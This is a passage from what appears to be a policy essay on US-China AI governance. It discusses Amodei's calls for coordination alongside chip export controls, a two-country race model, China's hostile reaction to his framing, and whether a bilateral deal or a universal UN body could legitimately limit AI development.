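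Sinha also thinks Amodei relies too much on chip controls. He cites a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four variables are the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these variables, both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear a trick, or the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. Sinha believes Amodei expects the last outcome. In the model, that outcome ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, so sharing evidence of accidents might do more good than restricting chips. A simple model cannot settle the matter, and a country without enough chips will probably advance more slowly however little it fears an accident. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts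 that export controls have slowed China but argues that they only delay its getting very powerful AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new incident channel and again called for coordination with China alongside export controls. He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

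### Describing China as a threat

Amodei's language about China may make the cooperation he wants harder to get. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and his view that slowing AI globally will require Chinese cooperation. A Foreign Ministry spokesman accused him of fearmongering. The state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. China denounced the NPT in the 1960s and had little interest in helping to write it, but now objects to AI rules that others might write without China.

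In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study concerned ordinary people, not the leaders who make decisions. He recommends talking about what both countries could lose, as he thinks the SALT negotiators did.

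However, harsh words about a rival can protect a leader from the charge of weakness, even when they reduce support for cooperation in general. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were more willing to support reconciliation with a rival when a hawkish president proposed it. Reagan called Soviet leaders liars and cheats and later won 93 Senate votes for the INF Treaty. An AI executive may not get the same protection, since he cannot sign a treaty and his company competes with Chinese ones.

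### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The case for a bilateral agreement is mostly practical. The United States and China have the most advanced AI companies, and each could undo the other's restraint. Neither has to approve of how the other governs to make a deal. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recommends quarterly meetings in a neutral country on dangers such as accidental nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI incidents. Bishop drafted it with an AI model and doubts that politics will allow it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, did not expect a treaty from the September talks but wanted the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

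A deal that slowed AI development in both the United States and China would preserve the gap between them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept permanent second place, so the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Such economic pressure would not void the agreement under the law of treaties, but it could give China a grievance and a reason to leave once it became stronger.

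In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an American-Chinese agreement on AI arms. A serious accident might change that quickly. *The scramble*, a post on a forum for people concerned with AI risk, predicts that leaders would then decide in an emergency, without years to train officials or develop verification methods. The nuclear notification convention of 1986 shows that governments can write a useful text within months of a disaster, but it only required states to share information. A hurried limit on AI development would be more likely to contain mistakes that the United States and China would then impose on everyone else.

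### A universal body

Supporters of a universal body argue that countries with no advanced AI companies have a strong claim to help write the rules, because an engineered virus or a runaway AI agent could harm them too. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks at the centre of setting standards. It says a body "whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition" should have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, objects that he never mentions the United Nations.

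The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes Anthropic's June report on self-improving AI as a call for a multilateral AI arms control regime.

A universal body would answer the great-power objection better than a deal between Washington and Beijing, but it would also let dozens of undemocratic governments help write the rules. In Buchanan's view their consent would add no legitimacy, so the body would have to earn legitimacy by protecting people and keeping the support of democracies. A voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which required separate majorities from two groups of countries, could prevent democracies and other states from outvoting each other. But such a rule works only if the leading AI powers join. The United States voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that can only write reports, and it seems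 unlikely to accept a body that could stop an American company from releasing a model.
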